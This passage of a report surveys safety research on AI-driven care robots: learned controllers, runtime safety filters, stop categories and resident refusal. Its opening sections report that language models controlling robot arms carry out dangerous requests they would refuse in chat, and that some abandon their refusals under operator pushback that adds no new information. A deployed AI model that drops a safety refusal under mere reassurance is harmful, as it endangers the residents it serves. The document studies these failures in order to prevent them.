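| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 28% |

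(Ranges cover several settings or models where Alt gives no single figure.)

A care home might prefer the open-weight models for privacy, because they can run on site without sending pictures of residents to another company. A chat test is not enough, because DeepSeek's model looked as safe as the GPT models in chat but less safe when it controlled the arm.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the dressing study, found worse results. The seven models tested, all proprietary, refused 73% of dangerous requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Results on a real robot were broadly similar. Every model refused less often when controlling a robot, including both GPT models in the table above.

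The two tests partly disagree because they count different things. Alt counted dangerous actions, whereas Sun, Leet and colleagues counted refusals, so a robot that tried a dangerous task and failed would look bad only in the second test. The models in that test also usually had to steer the gripper themselves, while Alt's could call ready-made skills and talk to the operator. It isn't clear whether this explains the whole difference. A developer would need to test the model with the care robot's own controls.

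Newer models are better at refusing actions that look violent. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), four of six recent models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. They are much worse at predicting physical consequences. In the study by Sun, Leet and colleagues, models controlling a real robot almost never refused to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In the 174 runs where they complied, the models' output never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models bring up these dangers in text. An oxygen tube under a resident's cardigan poses a similar problem, because a robot's action could cause harm without looking violent.

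*HazardArena* (2026) points out that vision-language-action models are trained mainly to predict or imitate movements, so they may not learn which feasible actions to refuse. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested eight of these models and reported a tension between generalising to new situations and staying safe. However, training on examples of safe decisions improved two small vision-language models in *EmbodiSafety* (2026).

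None of these robot-control tests had a robot dress, feed or lift a person. The 2026 review *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* found that few studies systematically report how such systems fail or how caregivers should step in when the system is uncertain.

### Refusal, pain and overconfidence

Neither dressing study tested whether the robot can recognise pain or refusal, and the designs suggest that it could not. Both teams cropped the camera data to the area around the arm, so the controller receives no image of a grimace. Hao and colleagues' training score rewards progress even when the arm pulls away, which teaches the controller to treat that movement as a disturbance to overcome.

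A general-purpose model could at least understand the word "no", but it might not stick to its own refusal. In Alt's test, an operator pushed back whenever a model declined a dangerous task. Models that controlled a robot gave in 22% of the time, about twice as often as in chat. Most did so after a reassurance that contained no new information. The GPT models never gave in.

Suppose a resident says no while a robot is dressing her. The robot pauses, and a care worker with five more people to dress says, "She's always like this, carry on." The care worker may know the resident well and be right, but the robot cannot tell. Alt suggests that anyone overriding the robot should have to acknowledge the specific hazard. For dressing, the care worker could have to say what the resident objected to and what has changed since.

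Overconfidence makes every other failure worse. Hao and colleagues' controller outputs only the gripper's next movement, with no measure of uncertainty, and it kept issuing movements after it lost track of the elbow. General-purpose models can express doubt in words, but they rarely recheck the scene after starting a task. Sun, Leet and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first picture.

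Robots may also understand some residents less well than others. The tests by Alt and by Sun, Leet and colleagues did not compare languages, and the latter used only one wording per task. A robot might ignore a refusal from a resident who returns to a childhood language as dementia advances, or whose speech is slurred after a stroke, even though it would obey the same refusal from someone else. Azeem and colleagues found that an old GPT-3.5 model rated blind, mute and paralysed people as less trustworthy. Newer models may not do this, but a robot that gave less weight to a disabled resident's "no" would be dangerous, so developers should test for it.

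### When a software update changes the robot's behaviour

A software update can change how a robot behaves after it has passed all its tests. No study here followed a care robot through an update, but Hao and colleagues did something similar in simulation by comparing several ways of retraining the same controller. The table shows the share of the upper arm covered, first on average and then when the person brings a hand down from their head.

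| Version of the controller | Average | Hand coming down from the head |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with camera data only | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Retrained with force, camera part frozen | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Retrained by imitation | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Three of the four updates improved the average but almost completely broke one movement. The imitation version also got worse on the largest arms, from 0.32 to 0.26. A manufacturer that looked only at the average would have released any of those three updates as an improvement.

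Replacing a single component can have a similar effect. When Hao and colleagues tried faster software for finding the garment in the image, the system performed worse, even though the controller had not changed. The software missed the shadows along the folds and left gaps in the point cloud.

General-purpose models add a further risk because another company often hosts them, and Alt notes that developers may change or withdraw proprietary models. A newer version is not always more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every dangerous text request from Sun, Leet and colleagues, and the later GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but neither model refused any request on the real robot.

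A care home therefore needs to know which version of every component its robot runs, including any model that another company hosts. After each change, the manufacturer should repeat the tests for every movement, garment and body type in the operating conditions, and compare each result with the old version's.

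## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits?

No set of tests covers every way a sleeve can catch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as not yet possible and recommends checks that run while the machine is working. On a care robot, such a check is a safety filter, separate software that changes or blocks a proposed movement before it breaks a constraint.

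The idea of a safety filter comes from outside robotics. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 fighter jet whose student pilot passed out in a tight turn in 2016. The jet went into a dive, and software that monitored its path rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The software did this without a model of what was wrong with the pilot, and a safety filter likewise needs no model of how a learned controller chooses its movements.

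### A controller, a checker and hardware

A dressing robot could have three layers of control:

- The learned controller outputs the next movement of the gripper.
- The checker compares this movement with fixed limits on force, speed and distance. It lets a permitted movement through unchanged, and reduces or replaces any other.
- The hardware limits the force even if both pieces of software fail. For example, a gripper can slip at a set pull, and a spoon holder can snap.

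A lighter robot arm also helps. In their review of contact limits, Zanella and colleagues note that lighter moving parts permit higher safe speeds. In the earlier upper-arm example, halving the robot's effective mass to 5 kilograms raises the permitted speed only from 0.57 to 0.63 metres a second if the person's arm can recoil, but from 0.27 to 0.39 if it is resting against an armrest.

Some checkers adjust the learned controller's command, while others replace the controller altogether. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design of the second kind, in which a monitor switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple safe one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note a drawback of each approach. Adjusting commands can cause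 chattering, or rapid flipping between commands, which on a dressing robot would shake the sleeve. Simplex has to switch controllers while the safe one can still recover, so a cautious design would interrupt dressing often.

*The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in a robot that drives around a home. A model predicts where a person will walk, which helps the robot choose efficient routes. Separate onboard sensors prevent collisions when the prediction is wrong. If no route is safe enough, the robot asks the person to move or waits. A robot that is partway through dressing someone cannot wait as easily.

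#### Why the checker has to be simple

A checker can enforce a limit such as "the pull stays below 35 newtons" without information about the garment. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this makes the checker easier to verify than the main controller, and that verifying it does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to verify the checker again when they update the learned controller.

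The learned controller still needs testing. Hobbs and colleagues say that a runtime check does not replace confidence in the system it supervises. If an update makes the dressing controller hit the force limit every few seconds, the check may prevent injuries, but the resident will be left half dressed.

#### Why it needs different sensors

Two copies of the same software will usually make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore favours different algorithms or sensors, which share fewer faults. It builds on a system for self-driving cars in which a neural network handles normal driving and a simpler algorithm checks for obstacles with a laser scanner. Engineers can use geometry to work out the minimum height of obstacle that this algorithm is certain to detect at a given distance, and from that a safe top speed.

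If the dressing controller and its checker both rely on the depth camera, the cardigan hides the elbow from both. A force sensor does not need a view of the elbow, and Hao and colleagues suggest adding a dedicated one to their robot. But a wrist sensor cannot measure the force of the robot's forearm pressing against the resident's chest. Torque readings from the joints can help detect this contact, so the robot should keep both.

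According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards bar the safety layer from using unverified learned information. They argue for an exception where the information does not depend on the function that the safety layer checks. Their example is lane detection, which is separate from obstacle detection. An equivalent is hard to find in dressing, because the arm's position affects nearly every decision the robot makes.

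### Compliant control and force-triggered stops

Impedance control makes an arm compliant, or able to give way, by having the motors imitate a spring and a damper between the gripper and its target position:

force = stiffness × distance to the target + damping × speed at which the gap grows

The checker also has to cap how far the target may be ahead of the gripper, because even a soft arm can pull hard if the target is far enough ahead. Suppose the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and a snag holds the gripper still. If the target is 5 centimetres ahead, the arm pulls with 10 newtons. If the learned controller keeps moving the target until it is 30 centimetres ahead, the pull reaches 60 newtons. A cap of 15 centimetres would limit the steady pull to 30 newtons.

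Designers of compliant robots often aim for passivity, which roughly means that the controlled robot does not generate energy. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) warns against treating passivity as proof that contact is safe, because passivity does not limit the energy a particular contact transfers to a person.

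In one test, a filter that limits a robot's kinetic energy as it approaches a contact cut the estimated peak force from 13.4 to 10.3 newtons when the arm ran into a soft object. A sustained force of about 9 newtons remained with or without the filter. There was only one trial for each condition, but the result is as expected from physics, because limiting the energy before contact reduces the initial impact but not the force from an arm that keeps pressing.

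A force-triggered stop is a simple way to deal with the pressing, but it acts only after the force passes the threshold, and the force keeps rising until the robot responds. In the earlier example of the resident who pulls away, the force rose by 100 newtons a second, so a delay of 50 milliseconds adds 5 newtons. The threshold would then have to be at least 5 newtons below the robot's force limit.

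### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function slows the robot before it reaches a limit. Engineers first define a safety margin, h, which is positive when the robot is within the limit and zero at its edge. The filter then permits only movements that obey this rule:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The margin, h, may shrink, but never faster than α times its current size. Suppose α is 2 per second and the robot must stay at least 0.1 metres from a person. Then h is the robot's distance from the person minus 0.1 metres.

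| Distance | Margin h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 |

The closer the robot gets, the slower it has to move. If it starts 0.3 metres away and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, it is about 0.13 metres away after one second and never reaches 0.1 metres.

The robot's safe speed also depends on the person's movement. If someone 0.15 metres away leans in at 0.3 metres a second, the robot has to back away at 0.2 metres a second or more.

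At each control step, the filter calculates the permitted movement that differs least from the learned controller's command. Suppose that at 0.15 metres the controller commands the robot to move towards the person at 0.3 metres a second and sideways at 0.2. In this simple case, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.1 metres a second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The choice of α depends on how hard the robot can brake. At 0.3 metres, an α of 2 requires the robot to slow down by 0.8 metres per second every second. An α of 10 would let it approach at 2 metres a second, but it would then have to brake at about twice the acceleration of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car is unsafe even though it has not hit the wall, because it cannot stop in time.

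The margin can be measured in energy instead of distance. Zanella, Roozing and Califano define it as an energy budget minus the kinetic energy of movement towards an expected contact. With a budget of 0.05 joules, their robot arm reached a peak speed of 0.56 metres a second, compared with 0.14 when the filter counted all of the arm's kinetic energy against the same budget. Their filter also does not restrict movement away from the contact, which would help a gripper that has to follow a person's arm as it pulls back.

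However, it needs the contact direction in advance, and backing away from a resident's arm may bring the robot closer to their face. The team leaves uncertain directions and several simultaneous contacts to future work.

### E²-CARE: fixed safety rules and rules written by a language model

E²-CARE, a system that Wu and colleagues developed at Cornell University, applies barrier functions to several care tasks. It builds a 3D map of the objects and people in the room and the robot's parts, including any tool it is holding. A planner chooses a sequence of skills, such as picking up food and bringing it to the mouth, and the filter adjusts each skill to the situation.

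The system has hard and soft constraints. Engineers write the hard constraints in advance, and the filter must never relax them. In an example with a knife, the robot must stay at least 0.1 metres from people and keep its own parts at least 0.05 metres from each other. A language model writes the soft constraints for each skill, using the map and the user's preferences. If the user is watching television during a meal, the arm should stay out of the line of sight. The filter may relax soft constraints when it cannot satisfy them all.

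This division is sensible because, even with a perfect map, the language model found only 89% to 95% of the constraints that human annotators had listed for the four tasks. Missing the rest is tolerable if the result is a blocked television, but not if a knife is involved. The model also writes the constraints only once per skill, so it may not account for a visitor who sits down while the skill is running.

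Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The table shows the average share of time that one of the robots satisfied every constraint.

| Task | E²-CARE | With perfect perception | Without adapting to constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, television on | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Feeding at a shared table | 90% | 95% | 36% |
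| Cooking near the care recipient | 92% | 100% | 46% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 83% | 89% | 31% |
| Bathing in a bathtub chair | 75% | 83% | 34% |
| Bathing in bed | 66% | 74% | 42% |
| Combing hair, television on | 87% | 97% | 38% |
| Combing hair during a conversation | 85% | 96% | 33% |

The constraints clearly help, but the range in the paper's text, 82.8% to 96.1%, leaves out both bathing tasks. Bed bathing is one of the most relevant tasks for a care home, and even perfect perception raised its score only to 74%.

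These scores combine hard and soft constraints, so a robot that scores 66% may have spent the other third of the time blocking a view rather than being too close to someone. A safety case would need separate figures for the hard constraints. The team reports that the robot completed around 95% of tasks without a collision. If that rate carried over to real meals, a resident who ate three meals a day with the robot would have about one failed or interrupted meal a week, possibly because of a collision.

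The user study covered feeding and meal preparation, with five participants per scenario, all aged 20 to 26. They rated the robot's safety, the appropriateness of its behaviour and their satisfaction on seven-point scales. In the feeding scenarios, the full system scored significantly higher than a version without constraints. For safety reasons, the team did not test the unconstrained version with knives.

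Encouragingly, the filter did supervise a learned controller near people, since the cutting and peeling skills came from a model trained on 300 demonstrations. When someone approached, the robot turned the blade away and moved back. But participants can rate only how safe a robot feels, and these volunteers could easily lean out of the way.

### What happens at the moment of contact

The 10-centimetre distance rule cannot apply when E²-CARE brings food to the mouth, which is when the resident is most exposed. E²-CARE then switches to compliant control with force feedback, and an emergency stop triggers if the force exceeds a preset limit.

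*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that separation rules can prevent useful contact if designers apply them too conservatively. It is difficult to relax such a rule only where contact is intended. The robot tested by Nanavati and colleagues mistook a reflection for a face, and a robot that made this error could relax the rule next to an eye. A safer design would relax it only for the tip of the utensil, within a small region in front of the mouth and at very low speed. The rest of the arm would still have to stay the required distance from the person.

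In dressing, contact lasts for most of the task, so the barrier can enforce a force limit instead, with h as 35 newtons minus the current pull on the sleeve. If α is 2 per second, a pull of 15 newtons may rise by at most 40 newtons a second. With the cardigan from the earlier example, the pull rises by 4 newtons per centimetre, so the gripper and the arm may move apart at up to 10 centimetres a second. At a pull of 30 newtons, the limit falls to 2.5 centimetres a second. If the resident then draws the arm back at 20 centimetres a second, the gripper has to follow at 17.5 or more.

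This calculation depends on how stiff the cloth is. In a cardigan twice as stiff, moving apart at 10 centimetres a second raises the pull by 80 newtons a second instead of 40, and any delay in the sensor or motors adds twice as much force. Each limit on the shoulder joint would need its own barrier.

### Checking the whole dressing task

A barrier function checks one movement at a time and cannot detect whether a dressing task is going badly overall. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) adds a slower layer that estimates how the task is likely to end.

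They model dressing as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. There are ten states:

- normal dressing, a possible snag, and a snag that gets worse without being detected
- choosing a remedy, asking a person for help, and trying to free the garment automatically
- snag resolved, dressing complete, task aborted, and arm returning to its home position

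The team required the probability of aborting to stay below 10% and the probability of completing the dressing to be above 90%. Software works out formulas for key probabilities in advance, so the robot only has to insert new numbers while working. If the risk gets too high, the robot can slow down, apply less force or stop the task.

The new numbers come from experience. The robot combines its original estimate with what it has observed:

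new estimate = c ÷ (c + k) × prior + k ÷ (c + k) × observed share

Here, k is the number of observations and c is the weight of the prior, the robot's starting estimate. Suppose the prior probability of a snag is 0.1 with a weight of 10, and the robot then records three snags in five equally weighted observations. The new estimate is 10/15 × 0.1 + 5/15 × 0.6, or about 0.27.

The method can also give recent observations more weight. If each observation counts half as much as the one after it, the estimate is about 0.37 when the three snags came last and 0.14 when they came first. This weighting would help if a resident's shoulder was getting stiffer. However, the resident has to go through several snags before the estimate changes much, so this layer cannot replace the force limit.

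Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the method on the mathematical model, not on a robot dressing people. They acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the continuous movements of the lower-level controllers. In the model, good help from a person can make up for poor automatic recovery, but a resident with dementia may be unable to give that help.

The thresholds also limit task failure, not injury. The model would count a dressing as complete even if it bruised the person's arm, and as aborted if the robot stopped to prevent the bruise. It assigns a reward of 20 to a completed dressing and a penalty of only 10 to an undetected snag that gets worse. For use in a care home, the method would need a state for injury or excessive force, with a limit far below 10%. A cap on aborted dressings should never make the robot less likely to stop.

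### What the guarantees cover

A barrier function mathematically guarantees that a robot stays within the limit if it starts there and always obeys the rule. But Hobbs and colleagues stress that this guarantee applies to a model and no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from that model. For a care robot, the sensors must locate the person correctly, the model of the robot and the body must be right, and the robot must be able to react in time.

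Perception is the weakest of these. Wu and colleagues say that their filter provides safety at the level of the controller, but that the safety of the whole system depends on accurate perception. The robot can therefore break the limit even when the filter works as designed. If the camera places an arm 5 centimetres too far away, the filter still permits an approach at 0.1 metres a second when the true distance is only 0.1 metres.

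The model of the body can be wrong in less obvious ways. The force limits come from healthy adults, and a barrier that enforces the wrong limit perfectly will still allow an injury. The robot's mass is also uncertain. An arm's effective mass changes with its posture and the direction of contact, according to the review by Zanella and colleagues. The ISO/TS 15066 approximation of this mass is often too cautious, but in some postures it is too low and permits an unsafe speed.

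A robot's reaction time includes camera and motor delays as well as computing time. E²-CARE needs about 4 milliseconds to detect a person and 0.15 to calculate a safe movement. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can add up to 33 milliseconds, and the motors then need time to slow the arm. The E²-CARE filter leaves out the motor delay because, in its equations, the joints reach the commanded speed instantly.

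It also limits how far the correction can depart from the original command. If a safe correction would exceed this limit, the equations have no solution, and designers must specify in advance what the robot does instead.

Designers can allow for known errors by widening the margin. If the camera may be off by 5 centimetres and a person may lean in at 20 centimetres a second during a 0.1-second delay, the minimum distance must increase by 7 centimetres. The wider margin is acceptable when a visitor is walking past, but when the robot is feeding a resident, it only makes the robot switch to force control sooner.

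Formal wording can make a requirement look stronger than it is. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 safety requirements for a dressing robot into 117 distinct logical statements. One says that the robot must stop "immediately" if it loses track of the user. In the logic, "immediately" means within the same step, and the team points out that this does not prove a real robot stops without delay. Another requires the robot to detect potential collisions with a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that misses one in ten could still comply. The 0.9 figure is based on an expert's experience in the laboratory.

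The translation was still useful because it revealed that some requirements contradicted each other. One required the robot to confirm an ambiguous command at once, while another required it to gather other kinds of input first. It is much better to find such contradictions before the robot is in use.

### Robots that ask for help when they are unsure

A barrier function enforces a limit that engineers have written down. It does not help the robot work out which of two cardigans a resident wants, or whether "help her with this sleeve" means putting it on or taking it off. Statistical methods address this kind of uncertainty by making the robot ask for clarification.

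Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, describe one such method:

1. The learned controller generates several possible movements.
2. Another learned model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the results in words.
3. The vision-language model gives a probability to each option, including "none of the above".
4. The robot discards options below a cut-off. If one movement is left, it carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over.

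The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a way of calibrating a model on examples with known answers. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to a correct answer at any point. With 99 examples and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives 0.6 to "put the sleeve on" and 0.25 to "take it off", both remain, so the robot asks.

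Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods without this calibration. They also compare it with KnowNo, an earlier method in which the robot asks about unclear instructions but is assumed to be able to carry out any plan it chooses. The "none of the above" option removes that assumption, which matters for a dressing robot because it may understand the request and still be unable to get the sleeve past a stiff elbow.

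This guarantee of 90% success is an average over all dressings, so it may not hold for an individual resident. If one dressing in ten involves a stiff shoulder, the robot could succeed in 95% of the other dressings but only 45% of those with stiff shoulders, and still average 90%. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples resemble the situations the robot works in, but residents with stiff shoulders are the people most likely to be missing from those examples.

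Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFECAST* that detectors built to predict when a learned controller is about to fail became less reliable when lighting, objects or instructions differed from the calibration data. In tests on a real robot with one controller, adding deliberately altered examples raised the average F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. But a rule that predicted failure every time scored 0.73, because the robot failed in more than half of the trials. With a second controller, the improved detector beat this rule by 0.81 to 0.77. Detectors like these are not yet good enough to be a care robot's only protection.

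Asking a question and getting an answer also takes several seconds, while the snagged sleeve in the earlier example left 0.2 seconds to react. So the robot should ask before it starts pulling and rely on the force limit after that.

Asking too many questions burdens the people who must answer them. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a feeding system that weighs the benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. They estimated this effort from an online study whose participants included 14 people with mobility limitations. The system adjusts its questions for users who find answering harder. In a care home, many of the questions would go to staff because the resident cannot answer. If robots dressed 20 residents between 7 and 9 a.m. and asked staff one question about each, staff would have to answer a question every six minutes.

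## What if stopping the robot is not safe, and who can intervene?

Most of the robots described so far stop as a last resort, when the force gets too high or someone presses a button. This works well in a factory, where a worker can usually step back from an arm that has stopped moving. But *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* warns that in care, an emergency stop can harm a person whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. Designers therefore can't assume that the robot should stand still after a fault. For each task, they have to choose a safe state, meaning a condition that the robot goes to after a fault and in which the risk to the person is acceptable.

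### What the three standard stops do

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains for one maker's cobots:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. Every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path.
- Category 1 slows the arm to a stop along its path and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also brings the arm to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

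Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, category 1 for the emergency button, and category 2 for protective stops.

All three leave the arm rigid, which can make it hard for anyone caught in it to get free. According to Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power*, moving a joint on an unpowered arm takes a hard push or pull, and the brakes are not designed to be released by hand. ManualsLib's *Emergency safety information*, from an ABB robot manual, warns that releasing the brakes can press the arm's weight harder onto a trapped person. The tool for releasing the brakes also needs power.

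Leaving the power on after a stop does not always help. Rainbow Robotics' *stop category* describes a category 2 stop in which the power stays on, but a change in the arm's position triggers a category 0 stop. A resident who tugs at the arm could therefore lock its brakes.

*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) describes an alternative. Its software checks a robot arm's forces, speeds and joint positions 1,000 times a second and reacts before the manufacturer's stop does. Of its five possible reactions, one freezes the arm, one lets it move with the push, two draw it back by 5 or 9 centimetres, and one makes it feel weightless so that a person can push it aside. Switching to a reaction takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. No reaction can soften the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of an impact, but most can relieve the clamping that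 follows. All five need working motors, so a care robot also needs a mechanical release for power failures.

### Safe states for four care tasks

| Case | Safe state | Type of stop | Power, brakes and release | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident suspended in a lift | Resident sitting or lying on a stable surface | Category 2, then slow lowering. Category 1 and lowering by hand if the motors are faulty | Brakes that hold the full load without power, a backup battery and a hand-operated lowering device | One care worker beside the resident and a second within call |
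| Arm trapped in a sleeve | Sleeve slack, with the gripper free to follow the arm | None of the three at first. Category 1 once the gripper has let go | Power until the garment is loose, and a gripper that slips or opens without power | A care worker within arm's reach |
| Utensil in the mouth | Utensil out of the mouth and away from the face | Category 2, then slow withdrawal | A utensil that comes off with a light pull, even without power | Someone who can treat choking within seconds |
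| Person leaning on a walking aid | Aid upright, still and bearing weight until the person can sit down | Category 1 with gentle braking | Brakes that hold without power but do not snap on while the wheels turn | A care worker beside anyone who needs steadying |

Holding a resident in mid-air is safe for a short time at most, because the sling keeps pressing on the same skin and the resident may panic. Ordinary patient hoists generally hold the load when the power fails and let staff lower the person by hand. A robotic lift needs both features. Releasing the brakes would drop the resident. Before lowering the resident, staff have to check what is underneath, because the wheelchair may have rolled away since the lift began.

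There is some evidence that an emergency stop works badly for a trapped arm. In three dressing trials that Rafiq and colleagues ran with an emergency stop as the only remedy, the pull on the sleeve reached 40 to 60 newtons. When they added force monitoring, the robot in one trial paused within 5 milliseconds of the pull passing 35 newtons, but took another 0.41 seconds to become compliant. In the earlier cardigan example, a resident who pulls away from a frozen gripper adds 80 newtons a second, so this delay could add 33 newtons. It is safer for the robot to slacken the sleeve before it stops. With the same cardigan, moving the gripper back 5 centimetres would reduce the pull by 20 newtons.

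The robot often managed this kind of recovery alone, clearing 20 of 23 serious snags by adjusting its own path. Participants who helped by hand cleared 25 of 31. However, the study had only two participants, both healthy, and the robot sometimes tried for 40 seconds before giving up. A resident should not have to hold up an arm for that long. *Do You Need a Hand?* (2023) proposes a second robot to support it. If a fault occurred, one robot would then have to slacken the sleeve while the other kept holding the arm.

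While a utensil is in the resident's mouth, a category 0 stop could push it sideways and a category 1 stop could lock it between the lips. The robot should instead withdraw it slowly along the path it entered by, keeping it level so that hot food doesn't spill. If the resident has bitten down, the arm should go limp until the bite loosens. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) reports tests with 11 able-bodied adults in which the robot aborted its movement above 3 newtons. The breakaway holder by Chang and colleagues, which snaps at 65 newtons, is therefore only a backup for sudden impacts.

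None of this stops a resident from choking. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) suggests using an alarm to alert nearby caregivers for people who cannot clear their own airway. Its participants had no trouble eating the chosen food, so the trials did not test this.

A walking aid has to stop gently. If it is moving at 0.5 metres a second and stops over half a second, it travels another 12.5 centimetres and decelerates at 1 metre per second squared. Stopping in a twentieth of a second takes ten times that deceleration, about equal to the acceleration due to gravity, and would throw the resident forward. The stop categories specify what happens to the power but not how gently the robot brakes, and Rainbow Robotics' version of category 1 brakes as hard as possible.

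A legged robot may also fall if it freezes mid-stride, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state of a factory humanoid as standing in balance rather than losing power and collapsing. Balancing would be harder with a resident holding on to the robot's arm.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes that a humanoid should continuously check whether it could stop safely from its present position. In a care home, the robot should also check whether stopping would leave the resident safe. For example, a lift should not raise anyone unless its battery has enough charge to lower them again.

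In a care home, only a care worker should be able to restart a stopped robot. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes a setting that lets a user push the robot to resume work after a protective stop, and Škerlj and Haddadin's software begins its recovery after a push of more than 10 newtons. A resident who wants the robot to go away may push it in the same way.

### Can the resident stop the robot?

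The resident is often the first to feel that something is wrong, so a stop control is worth having, but the resident has to be able to use it during the task. A resident being dressed has one arm in a sleeve, and a resident being lifted may have both hands inside the sling. Nanavati and colleagues connected a standard accessibility button to their feeding robot and mounted it within the user's reach. In a private home, the button and other equipment around the user left the robot so little room that he compared its movements to threading a needle.

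In the 2019 feeding trials, several participants tapped a touchscreen button repeatedly because it gave no feedback. If the same button pauses and resumes the robot, a second tap could undo the first, so stop and resume should be separate controls.

Voice commands can fail when a resident needs to stop the robot. People who operated Nanavati and colleagues' robot by voice or with a mouth joystick could not do so while chewing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that speech recognition still performs worse on older people's speech in noisy homes, especially when the speech is monotone or hesitant. They recommend that robots ask for confirmation before safety-critical actions. But when someone says "stop", the robot should reach a safe state before asking for confirmation.

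Gestures can help people who cannot speak or press a button. The FEAST feeding robot lets users define their own gestures, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*. However, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues suggest that a robot should wait until a pose has been stable for about one second to avoid false detections. That is too long for the snagged sleeve, which left only 0.2 seconds to react.

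Robots can also misread a movement as a stop command. In *WAFFLE*, users opened their mouths in anticipation of the food and accidentally stopped the robot. The team then made the robot ignore that signal during the last 5 centimetres of its approach. This is reasonable for adults who can press a button instead, but a care-home resident may change their mind at that point.

Pain reports have similar limits. Rafiq and colleagues' robot slowed down when a participant typed that it hurt, and stopped dressing them if it could not go any slower. Pulling a tight sleeve on more slowly may hurt just as much and for longer. The robot should slacken the sleeve at the first report of pain, and staff should watch for signs of pain in residents who cannot report it.

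Thomessen argues in *How to manage the safety of service robots* that nursing-home residents with impaired cognition cannot look after themselves around robots and are not formally responsible if a safety conflict occurs. The robot has to be safe for a resident with advanced dementia even if that resident never uses the stop control.

### Physical and psychological safety

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports on interviews and focus groups with 23 residents, care workers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would guide residents to therapy without handling them.

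For the groups, physical safety mostly meant not falling. All of them worried that residents might stumble, hit something or suddenly feel weak on the way. One therapist wanted a robot that dizzy residents could lean on, as they now lean on staff. Designers should expect residents to lean on the robot even if it isn't meant to bear weight, because a resident who feels faint will grab whatever is nearest.

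Psychological safety meant freedom from stress and discomfort. Care workers, therapists and relatives wanted the robot to reassure residents, for example by promising to accompany them. Residents wanted it to signal before overtaking them. Psychological and physical safety overlap because a frightened resident may fall.

An emergency stop can itself be frightening. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a dance workshop in which a robot arm came close to the thigh of a dancer who had taken off their prostheses. An operator cut the power, and the arm froze "with a loud clunk". A resident hanging in a sling would probably find both the noise and the silence afterwards alarming. The robot should stop quietly where possible and explain what has happened. It should not say that help is coming until a care worker has accepted the call.

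### Consent, refusal and restraint

In Zhong and Schmiedel's study, everyone except the residents wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant resident before accepting a refusal. One therapist said staff always try at least twice. But all groups agreed that the resident's decision comes first. One care worker made an exception for residents who cannot judge danger and want to walk back to their rooms alone.

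Any encouragement should come before the robot starts, because once it is holding a resident's clothing, it should loosen the sleeve at any sign of refusal. The home also has to offer help from a person, so that residents who refuse the robot don't have to go without breakfast or clean clothes.

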